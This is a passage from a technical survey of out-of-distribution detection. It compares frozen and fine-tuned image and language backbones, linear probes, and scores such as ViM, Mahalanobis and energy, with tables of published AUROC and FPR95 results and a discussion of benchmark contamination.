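ViM subtracts a scaled residual from the energy score, so an image scores well only if it has both strong logits and features near the main ID directions. Miyai and colleagues had expected such a combination to work because head-based scores did better on their unfamiliar images and feature-based scores did better on their familiar ones.

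On ImageNet-30, MoCo v2's energy score had an AUROC of only 62.2%, but ViM reached 100.0% because the photographs' residuals were large enough to outweigh their high logits. On CIFAR-100, the residual alone was weak (73.0% with MoCo v2), but adding it to the energy score raised AUROC from 85.6% to 89.6%.

A weak score can improve a stronger one if the two make different mistakes. Suppose that both scores follow normal distributions with the same spread for ID and OOD images, and that their errors are independent. The best weighted sum then has an AUROC A that satisfies

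Φ⁻¹(A)² = Φ⁻¹(A₁)² + Φ⁻¹(A₂)²

where A₁ and A₂ are the separate AUROC values and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The following table applies this formula to the energy and residual scores on CIFAR-100. Miyai and colleagues did not make this calculation.

| Backbone | Energy | Residual | Best independent sum | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 90.5% | 76.4% | 93.2% | 89.9% |
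| BYOL | 90.0% | 73.4% | 92.3% | 90.5% |
| SwAV | 87.7% | 73.2% | 90.6% | 90.8% |
| MoCo v2 | 85.6% | 73.0% | 89.0% | 89.6% |

ViM did about as well as two independent scores could for SwAV and MoCo v2. This fits how its two parts divide the feature space, since the residual covers only directions along which ID images vary little. The gain was small for BYOL, and ViM did worse than energy alone for the supervised backbone.

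### What the combination gives up

With the supervised backbone, ODIN (91.2%), ReAct (91.1%), MaxLogit (90.6%) and energy all did better than ViM on CIFAR-100. ViM's scaling factor α may be the reason. It depends only on the average sizes of the logits and residuals, so it can give the residual too much weight when the logits are already reliable. Choosing a better α would require OOD images or some assumption about them.

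Combining the energy and the residual into one score also lets a good value of one hide a bad value of the other. In the three-dimensional example, with α = 30, the typical ID image has a residual of 0.2 and a ViM score of 0.007. An image with an energy of 12 and a residual of 0.35 scores 12 − 10.5 = 1.5. ViM would rank it as more in-distribution than the typical image, although its residual is 75% larger.

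Using two separate tests avoids this. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) first filters out images from a different domain (a different general kind of picture), then applies kNN to the rest. The filter lowered the false-positive rate on OOD images from other domains in all five training runs, but changed it little on OOD images from the ID domain. Each test also rejects some ID images, so both need looser thresholds than they would alone. If their errors are independent, each must accept about 97.5% of ID images for the pair to accept 95%.

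The extra computation at inference is a minor concern for most probes, although Miyai and colleagues name it as the main drawback of feature-based detectors. Even an exhaustive kNN search for Food-101 takes only around 155 million multiplications per image, while the ResNet-50 backbone needs about 4 billion. ViM needs even less computation than kNN, but its score depends on the head, so a user who retrains the head to add a class also has to recompute the origin, the main directions and α.

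ViM's lead over ODIN also rests on few results. It averages 2.6 points across all four backbones, but only 0.8 without MoCo v2. Half of each average comes from ImageNet-30, where the OOD images are sharp photographs and the ID images are enlarged, and a residual can respond to sharpness just as kNN can. Miyai and colleagues report ViM only for CIFAR-10, so its performance on familiar images remains untested for ID tasks such as Food-101 and Caltech-101, where both ID and OOD images are ordinary photographs.

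## Freezing the network compared with fine-tuning it

The failures on familiar images all came from probes on frozen backbones. Full fine-tuning can change where familiar images lie in feature space. If it removes the failures, the weakness is specific to linear probing, and a user with enough data and computing power can avoid it by fine-tuning.

Results comparing frozen and fine-tuned networks can look contradictory because researchers use "out-of-distribution" in two senses. Some studies measure classification accuracy under covariate shift, for example on drawings instead of photographs. Others measure whether a detector rejects inputs from new classes. An approach that does better on one measure may not do better on the other.

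### Accuracy on shifted images

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues studied accuracy in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022). They trained classifiers on six datasets and tested them on ten shifted ones with the same classes. In one case, the training images were sketches and the test images were photographs, clip art and paintings. In another, the class "bear" contained black bears and sloth bears in training but brown bears and polar bears in the test. All these test images are still in-distribution (ID). The table gives average accuracy.

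| Training method | Original test images | Shifted test images |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Fine-tuning gained about two points on the original data and lost about seven on the shifted data. Kumar and colleagues explain the loss with a model in which the backbone is a matrix B and the head a vector v, so the output is vᵀBx. If the rows of X are the training inputs and Y holds the correct outputs, the gradient of the squared error with respect to B is

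2v(XBᵀv − Y)ᵀX

If a direction u is orthogonal to every training input, then Xu = 0, so fine-tuning never changes its features Bu. Fine-tuning does change the features of the training inputs, and the head adapts to those changes, so it fits the unchanged features badly. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

For example, suppose that the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂, that pretraining has produced the single feature z = x₁ + x₂, and that x₂ is 0 in all the training data. Linear probing finds a head weight of 2, which gives the correct output for every input. Fine-tuning in very small steps from a head weight of 0 changes both the head and the feature, ending with z = 1.60x₁ + x₂ and a head weight of 1.25. The output is then 2x₁ + 1.25x₂, which fits the training data perfectly but is too low whenever x₂ is positive. If the user trains the head first, fine-tuning starts with a head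 weight of 2 and no error, so the weights don't change. Real features are never this good, but the same reasoning motivates probing before fine-tuning.

Stopping fine-tuning earlier does not solve the problem. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the shifted test images to choose the stopping point, fine-tuning reached 61.3%, against 67.1% for probing. They also measured how far the features moved on the dataset with the bears. Fine-tuning moved the features of the original images by 0.0188 on average and those of the shifted images by 0.0167. The shifted images' features moved less, as predicted, but the difference is small for a theory in which unseen directions do not move at all. Probing before fine-tuning reduced the two distances to 0.0011 and 0.0009.

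The argument depends on good pretrained features and a large shift. Fine-tuning did better on the two test sets that closely imitate the original data, scoring 92.3% against 82.7% on a remake of CIFAR-10 and 71.5% against 69.7% on a remake of ImageNet. It could also do better with MoCo v1, a weaker predecessor of MoCo v2.

This comparison doesn't show how well either kind of network detects new classes. In the example, the probe outputs 2 for the input (0, 1), and the fine-tuned model outputs 1.25. The lower output is an error if the input is a shifted member of a known class, but it helps detection if the input belongs to no known class. Feature distortion could therefore reduce accuracy on shifted images while improving detection of new classes.

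### Familiar images after fine-tuning

Miyai and colleagues repeated one of their tests with full fine-tuning, using CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution (ID) task and ImageNet-30 as the familiar out-of-distribution (OOD) set. The table compares the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability (MSP) with that of the earlier probes.

| Backbone | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, supervised | 95.8% | 97.1% |
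| ResNet-50, BYOL | 86.0% | 95.7% |
| ResNet-50, SwAV | 81.1% | 94.2% |
| ResNet-50, MoCo v2 | 69.4% | 93.0% |
| ViT-S, supervised | 98.2% | 99.4% |
| ViT-S, DINO | 80.0% | 99.1% |

MoCo v2's gap to the supervised ResNet shrank from 26 points to four, and DINO's gap to the supervised ViT shrank from 18 points to less than one. Freezing therefore accounted for most of the two models' weakness in this test.

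Miyai and colleagues attribute the change to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge when a network trains on a new task. On this view, the fine-tuned backbone has lost its information about the ImageNet classes, so images of those classes have become unfamiliar to it. They did not measure forgetting, which would have required training a new ImageNet head on each fine-tuned backbone.

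Forgetting is unlikely to be the full explanation. The supervised backbones also improved, although their knowledge of the familiar classes was supposed to explain their good results. DINO's probe had reached only 86–87% on unfamiliar images, so turning familiar images into unfamiliar ones would not by itself produce 99.1%. Fine-tuning probably also taught the backbone to respond mainly to patterns that distinguish the ten CIFAR classes, so a picture of a hotdog activates the head only weakly. Sharpness may also have contributed, because the fine-tuned networks had adapted to blurred pictures.

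Miyai and colleagues also did not fine-tune on CIFAR-100, the hardest case, where the probes on MoCo v2, iBOT and DINO had been close to chance. They did not try other scores on the fine-tuned networks either. A user with a frozen MoCo v2 backbone could instead switch to ViM, which takes less compute than fine-tuning and had already worked almost perfectly on this task.

### New classes close to the ID classes

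Tests between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 avoid the difference in sharpness. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (*Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2021) fully fine-tuned Vision Transformers on CIFAR-100 after supervised pretraining on ImageNet-21K. With CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 95.5% on ViT-B/16 and 98.0% on the larger ViT-L/16, compared with about 85% for the best earlier result. The researchers also sorted images by hand and estimated their own AUROC at 96%, although they only had to remember CIFAR-10's ten classes.

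Frozen networks of that time did much worse. In Ren and colleagues' tests, the same distance reached only 67.2% on a frozen ViT-B/16. A plot by Fort and colleagues suggests why. In the frozen ViT, sunflowers and turtles (both ID) and automobiles (OOD) already formed separate groups, but the automobiles did not have clearly larger Mahalanobis distances until the network was fine-tuned.

Fine-tuning did not remove the effect of pretraining labels in this harder test. Fort and colleagues fine-tuned a self-supervised DINO backbone to 89.0% accuracy and, for a fair comparison, stopped training the supervised ViT early, at 88.7%. The supervised network had the higher AUROC, with 93.1% versus 88.8% using Mahalanobis and 88.8% versus 81.3% using MSP. Miyai and colleagues' fine-tuned DINO nearly matched its supervised counterpart, but on a task where the OOD classes were easier to tell from the ID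 classes.

A simple classifier can also learn the distinction if it has OOD examples. Fort and colleagues trained a linear classifier with extra outputs for the OOD classes, which came from CIFAR-10, and used the total probability of the ID classes as the score. One image per OOD class raised the AUROC to 98.7%, and ten images per class raised it to 99.5%. In most applications, however, the user does not know the OOD classes in advance.

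In *How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection*, Müller and Hein (2024) made the largest comparison of the same networks before and after fine-tuning. They evaluated 296 Vision Transformers fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. For 27 ViT-B/16 backbones pretrained on ImageNet-21K, they also applied the Mahalanobis distance to the features before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned each of these backbones at two learning rates, which gives 54 comparisons. They tested separately on NINCO, the hand-checked set of photographs, and on synthetic images such as noise, which should be easy to reject. The table shows averages of their published FPR95 values.

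| ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21K | NINCO | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 60.3% | 83.5% |
| Fine-tuned, learning rate 0.01 | 34.8% | 11.8% |
| Fine-tuned, learning rate 0.03 | 37.9% | 54.5% |

On NINCO, fine-tuning helped in all 54 cases, by between 2.6 and 53.5 points. On the synthetic images, four of the 27 backbones got worse at the higher learning rate. Classification accuracy was a poor indicator of this. From the lower rate to the higher one, one backbone's accuracy fell only from 84.5% to 83.9%, but the share of synthetic images it accepted rose from zero to 48%.

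The most reliable method combined strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights) during pretraining with the lower learning rate. All 14 networks trained this way accepted at most 1% of the synthetic images. Müller and Hein suspect that weight decay gives the feature space a useful structure and that gentle fine-tuning preserves it. This resembles Kumar and colleagues' advice, although the two studies measured different things. Normalising the feature vectors, as in Müller and Hein's later Mahalanobis++, might also prevent some of the failures before fine-tuning.

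Fine-tuning did not make distance-based detection work on every backbone. On CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K, detectors using the Mahalanobis distance commonly accepted more than 90% of the OOD images as in-distribution, and MaxLogit was the best score.

### Linear probes on ImageNet

Of these detection studies, only Miyai and colleagues' compares fine-tuning with a trained linear head. The frozen results from Ren and colleagues and from Müller and Hein use features alone, so they show how well a distance detects out-of-distribution inputs on an unmodified backbone, not how well a probe's logits do.

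Adaloglou, Michels and colleagues (2023) trained linear heads in *Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. With ImageNet as the ID task and CLIP ViT-H as the backbone, the probe averaged 93.4% AUROC over five OOD sets, compared with 86.1% for a fine-tuned version of the same network. This reverses the pattern in the CIFAR experiments, but the comparison has two flaws.

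The first flaw is that the probe used the energy score and the fine-tuned network used MSP, so part of the 7.3-point advantage could come from the score. On the largest CLIP model, ViT-G, switching a probe from MSP to energy raised AUROC from 89.1% to 90.4% on NINCO and from 88.1% to 92.9% on ImageNet-O, a set of photographs from ImageNet-21K classes outside ImageNet-1K. The second flaw is that several of the five OOD sets, especially Places, contain objects from ImageNet's own classes. The results are less one-sided on NINCO, which has no such objects.

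| CLIP backbone, NINCO as OOD | AUROC, probe | AUROC, fine-tuned | FPR95, probe | FPR95, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 79.2% | 80.9% | 78.3% | 63.7% |
| ViT-L | 86.3% | 84.3% | 67.1% | 56.8% |
| ViT-H | 89.8% | 83.9% | 55.4% | 55.5% |

The linear probe on CLIP had a higher AUROC than the fine-tuned network on the two larger backbones, ViT-L and ViT-H. But at the threshold that keeps 95% of ID images, the probe accepted far more OOD images than the fine-tuned network on ViT-B and ViT-L, and the two were equal on ViT-H.

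A second comparison by Adaloglou and colleagues is better controlled. It uses three backbones pretrained on ImageNet-21K. For the ImageNet tasks, the probes and the fine-tuned networks both use the energy score. For the CIFAR tasks, the fine-tuned networks use the Mahalanobis distance. Each cell gives the probe's AUROC, then the fine-tuned network's.

| ID task and OOD images | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-L | ResNet-50 and ViT-B hybrid |
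|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, with NINCO as OOD | 95.4% / 88.8% | 95.2% / 91.3% | 95.9% / 92.9% |
| ImageNet, with ImageNet-O as OOD | 94.9% / 85.8% | 95.3% / 92.1% | 95.8% / 92.1% |
| CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as OOD | 93.0% / 91.3% | 89.8% / 97.9% | 89.2% / 96.2% |
| CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as OOD | 98.0% / 96.3% | 94.3% / 98.5% | 96.6% / 98.5% |

The probes outperformed fine-tuning in all six ImageNet comparisons, by three to nine points. On CIFAR, the two transformer-based networks did better after fine-tuning, while ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, did slightly better frozen.

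The ImageNet rows seem to contradict Müller and Hein's finding that fine-tuning always helped on NINCO. The difference in scoring methods probably explains much of the disagreement, because a trained head can select the directions that matter for the ID classes, while a Mahalanobis distance on frozen features counts every direction. The best of Müller and Hein's 54 fine-tuned networks reached 94.6% AUROC on NINCO, and all three of Adaloglou and colleagues' probes did slightly better. The architectures differ, so the ranking is uncertain, but fine-tuning was clearly not necessary for a good result.

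Pretraining on ImageNet-21K probably helped these probes, because that dataset includes labels for most of NINCO's classes and is the source of ImageNet-O. A frozen backbone keeps the arrangement of features learned from those labels, whereas fine-tuning on 1,000 classes does nothing to preserve it. CIFAR images are blurred and unlike the pretraining data, so fine-tuning the backbone can help more there. This explanation fits the results for the two networks with transformers better than those for ConvNeXt-B, and no experiment has isolated the effect. If the explanation is right, the choice between freezing and fine-tuning depends on how close the ID task is to the pretraining data and on whether pretraining supplied labels for the OOD classes.

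A good head for CLIP does not require human labels. Adaloglou and colleagues' pseudo-label probing uses CLIP to label each training image with the ID class whose name best matches the image, then trains a linear head on those labels. On ViT-G with NINCO as OOD data, this head had an AUROC of 88.7%, against 90.4% with the true labels. The amount of data seems to matter more. With true labels but only ten images per class, the energy score's AUROC fell to 83.0%, below the 84.0% of a nearest-neighbour score that used no labels. Detection may therefore suffer before the user notices a problem when a probe has little training data.

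Freezing a public backbone also creates a security risk. Adaloglou and colleagues slightly altered CIFAR-10 images so that their CLIP features resembled those of randomly chosen CIFAR-100 images. The AUROC of the nearest-neighbour score fell from 87.6% to 50.3%, about chance level. The attack uses only the backbone, so anyone with the public weights can prepare such images without access to the user's head or detector. Fine-tuning changes the features, which might make the attack less effective, but Adaloglou and colleagues did not test whether the altered images also fool other networks.

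### Newer frozen backbones

The studies from 2021 suggested that a detector needs fine-tuning to recognise new classes close to the ID classes. Barkley and colleagues revisited this in 2026 with DINOv3, using frozen features and no head. The table compares their result with those of the earlier studies, using CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data.

| Network | Backbone | Linear head | Score | AUROC |
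|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ViT-B | fine-tuned | trained with the backbone | Mahalanobis | 88.8% |
| ViT-B, ImageNet-21K | fine-tuned | trained with the backbone | Mahalanobis | 95.5% |
| ViT-L, ImageNet-21K | fine-tuned | trained with the backbone | Mahalanobis | 98.0% |
| ViT-L, ImageNet-21K | frozen | linear probe | energy | 89.8% |
| CLIP ViT-G | frozen | linear probe | energy | 96.3% |
| CLIP ViT-G | frozen | none | relative Mahalanobis | 96.3% |
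| CLIP ViT-G | frozen | none | Mahalanobis | 73.1% |
| DINOv3 ViT-L | frozen | none | ReSCOPED | 94.3% |

A frozen self-supervised backbone from 2025 did better than a fine-tuned one from 2021 and came within about a point of the fine-tuned ViT-B. It was still nearly four points behind the fine-tuned ViT-L, which is about the same size as the frozen backbone. The choice of score can also matter a lot on a frozen network. With CLIP, the relative Mahalanobis distance did 23 points better than the ordinary one.

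Barkley and colleagues also tested a 200-class subset of ImageNet with two harder OOD sets, NINCO and SSB-hard, which both contain classes close to ImageNet's. Detection with the label-free Mahalanobis distance improved steadily with backbone size.

| Frozen DINOv3 backbone | SSB-hard | NINCO |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 71.4% | 70.0% |
| ViT-B | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| ViT-L | 86.5% | 90.8% |

Larger backbones did not always improve detection. With CIFAR-10 as the ID task and images of house numbers as OOD data, AUROC fell from 99.7% on the smallest of the three backbones to 98.3% on the largest.

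These results show that simple detectors on a frozen network can now do well on near OOD data. Barkley and colleagues did not fine-tune DINOv3, so fine-tuning may still help. They also trained no classifier, so they did not test the logits of a linear probe on the same features.

### Language models

*Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) makes the same comparison for text, where the backbone is a language model and z summarises a sentence or document. It compares frozen and fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, using distances in feature space, with no head on the frozen version. The table gives FPR95 for the k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) score, with ordinary cross-entropy training for the fine-tuned version.

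| ID text | OOD text | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| newsgroup posts | sentence pairs from a test of logical inference | 0% | 41.0% |
| newsgroup posts | long film reviews | 1.9% | 29.2% |
| long film reviews | short film reviews | 21.0% | 74.1% |
| some categories of news | other categories of news | 84.5% | 46.5% |

The frozen model detected OOD text almost perfectly when the text came from a different source, but poorly when it came from the same source and covered a new topic. Uppaal and colleagues attribute this to how the features cluster. RoBERTa's pretraining groups texts by domain, so newsgroup posts form one cluster and film reviews another. Fine-tuning splits the ID cluster into one cluster per class, and text from other domains then falls between them. With one fine-tuning method, AUROC on the inference sentences fell from 95.5% after one pass through the training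 data to 91.9% after ten. The news categories all share a domain, so detecting a new topic among them depends on the class clusters.

The third row differs from the others because both sets of film reviews have the same two classes, positive and negative. A detector that rejects the short reviews is therefore rejecting inputs that the classifier might label correctly. In the first two rows, differences in length and format may make detection easier, as differences in sharpness do for images.

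Good detection on frozen features does not guarantee a usable classifier. When Uppaal and colleagues trained a linear probe on RoBERTa, its in-distribution accuracy reached only 61% after 100 passes through the training data. Doing both tasks would require fine-tuning one copy of the model to classify text and keeping the original for detection.

In another 2023 study with a similar conclusion, Sishuo Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning language models helped them detect changes of meaning but made them much worse at detecting other changes, such as style or source. Like Kumar and colleagues, they blamed fine-tuning for distorting general features that the new task does not need. Their remedy combines a score from the original model with one from the fine-tuned model.

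Larger language models have since improved on some of these results. Barkley and colleagues tested frozen Qwen3 models on CLINC150, a set of requests to a virtual assistant, with requests outside the supported intents as OOD data. The label-free Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 90.3% with the 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 79.1% with a frozen BERT (an older and much smaller model) and 82.1% with the best fine-tuned BERT. On movie-review sentences, with text from other sources as OOD data, the frozen Qwen3 model reached only 95.1%, compared with 96.5% for the frozen BERT and 98.1% for the fine-tuned BERT. Because Qwen3 and BERT also differ in size and age, comparing the frozen Qwen3 model with the fine-tuned BERT doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning on either task.

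Frozen features have a practical advantage with language models, which compute them anyway while reading the prompt. ReSCOPED, the diffusion-based detector, added 5.4 milliseconds per prompt on one graphics card. A system could use the detector's score to refuse a request before generating any text, although the score is unstable when the model has read only the first few words.

In 2025, Andi Zhang and colleagues proposed a detector that needs both versions of a language model. Such a model assigns a probability to every text, so one can compare the fine-tuned model's probability with the pretrained model's:

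S(x) = log p_fine-tuned(x) − log p_pretrained(x)

Probability under the fine-tuned model is a poor OOD score on its own, because short or common phrases are probable under any language model. Suppose an OOD sentence has a log probability of −40 before fine-tuning and −42 after, while an ID sentence has −60 before and −45 after. The OOD sentence is more probable under the fine-tuned model, but subtracting the earlier log probability from the later one gives −2 for the OOD sentence and 15 for the ID sentence, so the ID sentence correctly scores higher.

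A likelihood ratio is the best possible test of which of two known distributions produced an input. The OOD distribution is normally unknown, so the pretrained model is used here as a substitute because it was trained on a very broad range of text. The better it models the text that appears as OOD input, the better the substitute should be. The model's familiarity with OOD inputs is therefore useful evidence here, although such familiarity caused trouble for probes on self-supervised image backbones.

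The method does not transfer directly to a linear probe on an image backbone, because DINOv3 and CLIP turn an image into a feature vector but don't assign the image a probability. The relative Mahalanobis distance is also a likelihood ratio, but both of its distributions are fitted to ID features, so its reference distribution doesn't include the rest of the backbone's pretraining data.

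## What feature-based detectors still miss

Detectors on frozen features now exceed 90% AUROC on some hard tests, but they still accept many images of new classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the approach itself is the problem, so better scores may not fix this. A feature-based score measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images, and a head-based score measures how uncertain the classifier is about the label. Neither measures how likely the image is to come from a different distribution. A feature-based detector can therefore accept an image of a new class because its features are typical, or reject an unusual image of a known class.

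The extended version of *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* uses one-dimensional data to show that a better model of the in-distribution (ID) data is not always a better detector. The ID values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the out-of-distribution (OOD) values follow one with mean 2 and the same standard deviation. An exact model of the ID data ranks inputs by −x², as a Mahalanobis distance would, and achieves an AUROC of 85.5%. Ranking by −x achieves 92.1%, the highest any score can reach here, even though it corresponds to a model that puts the ID mean at minus infinity.

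The same example also shows why a distance is a sensible choice when the user doesn't know which kind of outlier will arrive. If the OOD values had a mean of −2 instead, the AUROC of −x would drop to 7.9%, while that of −x² would stay at 85.5%. On each kind of outlier, the distance has an AUROC a few points lower than a score suited to that kind.

### Features that overlap

If a new class has the same features as a known one, no feature-based score can separate them. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) and then tested it on dogs. The training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, and their features overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 53.7%.

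A large pretrained backbone has learned far more than the ID task requires, so its ID and OOD features should overlap less. To measure the remaining overlap, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to separate ID from OOD features using examples of both, then tested it on held-out images from the same two datasets. A real detector has no OOD examples, so Li and colleagues use the oracle's AUROC as a proxy for the best any feature-based detector could do, and treat the gap between that and a perfect score as irreducible error.

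They applied this test to 12 networks, with ImageNet as the ID data and ImageNet-OOD as the OOD data. The error fell slowly as networks grew, and it was still above 5% for the largest DINOv2 model, ViT-G/14. Even a detector with an AUROC of 95% accepts about 25% of OOD images at the threshold that keeps 95% of ID images, if scores for ID and OOD images follow normal distributions with equal spread.

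On every network, the best of six detection scores (MSP, MaxLogit, energy, ViM, and the ordinary and relative Mahalanobis distances) had a lower AUROC than the oracle. On the largest DINOv2 model, MaxLogit accepted 44.8% of the ImageNet-OOD images as in-distribution.

### Directions that add only noise

Much of the gap between detectors and the oracle comes from directions of feature space that don't help distinguish the particular OOD data from ID data. If OOD images differ from ID images by three standard deviations along one direction and not at all along the others, a Mahalanobis distance over that direction alone has an AUROC of about 97%. Adding 31 uninformative directions lowers it to about 76%, and adding 1,023 lowers it to about 56%.

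Li and colleagues measured this loss on four ImageNet classifiers, two ResNets and two Vision Transformers. They ran a principal component analysis on the ID and OOD features together and kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever gave the Mahalanobis distance the highest AUROC. This raised AUROC by more than ten points on average. For the transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap to the linear oracle.

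A user can't select components by how much they improve detection, because that requires the OOD images. Components that help on one OOD dataset can also hurt on another. On the smaller transformer, the 32 components that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made detection clearly worse on textures and on iNaturalist plants. The relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM are designed to reduce the influence of unhelpful directions using ID data alone. Both helped on the ResNets, but on the transformers they gave little or no improvement over the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

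Weighting the directions differently can also help. On a ResNet-50, Li and colleagues moved the covariance matrix step by step towards the identity matrix, which gives all directions equal weight instead of favouring those with low variance. Each step made the matrix a less accurate description of the ID features but improved detection of ImageNet-OOD. This change won't help every network, because Janiak and colleagues had found that the low-variance directions were the most useful ones for a Vision Transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

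Training on some outliers teaches a model which directions matter, but only for similar outliers. In another experiment, a ResNet-18 learned to distinguish keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third, "OOD" class. It then recognised bottles and cans as OOD but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Li and colleagues also tested a Bayesian last layer on features from an ImageNet network, with airplanes, dogs and trucks as the ID classes. As the training set grew, the uncertainty in the weights shrank, and detection performance fell toward that of an ordinary head. The noise in IBProbit prevents such shrinkage, but the user has to choose how much noise to use without knowing the OOD data.

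### Is the linear oracle a true limit?

Some feature-based methods can have a lower error than the oracle, because the oracle is linear and distance scores are not. In the earlier three-dimensional example, the two ID classes had means at (3, 0.5, 0.2) and (0.5, 3, 0.2). Suppose all the OOD images lie halfway between these means. Any linear score then has an AUROC of 50%, because any gain on one ID class is offset by an equal loss on the other, but the class-wise Mahalanobis distance separates the OOD images from both classes almost perfectly.

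The true limit is the AUROC of the likelihood ratio between the ID and OOD features. A linear classifier reaches it only in special cases, such as two normal distributions with the same covariance. The oracle also learns from a finite number of images, so it may fall short even of the best linear score. Mislabelled images could also cause a little of the remaining error. Rozumnyi and colleagues found 655 of them in ImageNet's validation set, or 1.3% of the set. If a detector ranks them like other OOD images, as it should, counting them as ID will lower its AUROC by about 0.7 points.

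In another respect, the oracle sets too high a bound. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) excludes all living organisms from its dataset, while many of ImageNet's own classes are animals. A linear oracle can therefore gain AUROC just by treating animals as in-distribution, a rule that would fail on animals outside ImageNet's classes. A detector cannot learn this shortcut without OOD examples, so part of the gap between detectors and the oracle is probably impossible to close and not worth closing.

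The oracle is best understood as an estimate of how much information about one OOD dataset a linear probe can extract from the features. Read this way, the experiments still strongly support half of the argument. Irrelevant directions should be at least as much of a problem for frozen backbones as for networks trained on the ID classes. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) uses a different set of tests and reports the same kind of gap between an oracle and detectors that have no OOD examples.

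Feature distance doesn't directly measure whether an input belongs to a new class, but it can still be useful because new classes often have unusual features. The large DINOv3 model reached 90.8% on NINCO with a simple distance and no OOD images. That figure is an average over 64 chosen classes, and it doesn't show how well the method handles inputs missing from the benchmark.

### Blank and striped images

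Bitterwolf and colleagues made 17 sets of 400 synthetic images that any detector should reject. Some are entirely black, white or grey, and others contain coloured stripes, blobs or noise. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of a set's images at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. ViM, Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis each failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 ImageNet models. The table shows the share of images that detectors accepted on a ConvNeXt trained only on ImageNet-1K.

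| Score | Black | White | Grey | Horizontal stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60.5% |
| ViM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87.5% |
| Cosine similarity | 0% | 0% | 0% | 27.5% |

These failures could matter in practice, because a covered lens or a broken camera can produce a blank image. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K solved only part of the problem. With the pretrained ConvNeXt, both ViM and Mahalanobis rejected all the striped images but still accepted every black, white and grey one. With a pretrained Vision Transformer, Mahalanobis rejected every blank image, but ViM accepted every white one and 46% of the grey ones.

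Short feature vectors, which Müller and Hein later identified as a weakness of the Mahalanobis distance, probably explain many of these errors. The cosine score uses only the angle between an image's features and the nearest class mean:

S_cos = max_k (μ_k · z) / (‖μ_k‖ ‖z‖)

The cosine score, which ignores feature length, failed several tests on only 7 of the 26 models. But ignoring length does not always prevent these failures. kNN also normalises the features, yet it failed 14 of the 17 tests on one transformer without larger-scale pretraining. The cosine score can also be much weaker on real photographs. On the pretrained Vision Transformer, it accepted 46.0% of the NINCO images, compared with 27.5% for Mahalanobis.

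Nearly all of the 26 models were trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K, so none of these results comes from a linear probe. The closest evidence for frozen backbones is Müller and Hein's test before fine-tuning, in which a detector using the Mahalanobis distance classified most synthetic images as in-distribution.

Feature-based detectors also fail unexpectedly on ordinary objects. On the pretrained ConvNeXt, the Mahalanobis distance accepted 88% of the gramophones in NINCO, while MSP, kNN and cosine similarity rejected all of them. It also accepted 92% of the long-tailed silverfish, an insect, compared with 8% on the Vision Transformer. That transformer had the best average result of all the models, but it accepted 84% of the donuts, which it often confused with bagels. Averaging over many classes hides such failures, so Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend reporting results for each class.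 The choice of network matters as much as the choice of score. In 2026, Krumpl and colleagues noted that researchers had still paid little attention to how training strategies affect post hoc detectors.

### Known objects in the OOD sets

Bitterwolf and colleagues checked supposed OOD images by hand and found that many contain an object from a known class. Sometimes the categories overlap, as when a "hayfield" picture counts as OOD although ImageNet has a class for hay. In other cases the object happens to be in the picture, such as a plane in a picture of the sky or a plate next to a table knife.

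The table lists the share of such images in common OOD sets for ImageNet. The last column gives the AUROC of an otherwise perfect detector that scores these images like ordinary ID images. Bitterwolf and colleagues did not calculate these AUROC values.

| OOD set | Images with an ID object | AUROC of such a detector |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 70.3% |
| Species | 57.0% | 71.5% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 79.2% |
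| Textures | 25.6% | 87.2% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 89.9% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 97.6% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 98.8% |

On Places, this detector would have an FPR95 of about 57%, even though it makes no real mistakes on OOD images. Contamination also penalises better classifiers. In one picture, a Vision Transformer recognised oranges behind a flying fox and gave the image a high score, which the test counted as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 mistook the animal for a squirrel monkey with low confidence, and the test counted its rejection as a success.

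Removing the contaminated images lowered the Vision Transformer's FPR95 on Species by 33.2 points for Mahalanobis and 25.6 points for MSP. On Places, the reductions were 26.3 and 19.6 points. Contamination had therefore made the feature-based score's advantage look smaller than it was. The best method for this network also changed, from ViM on the older datasets to Mahalanobis distance on NINCO.

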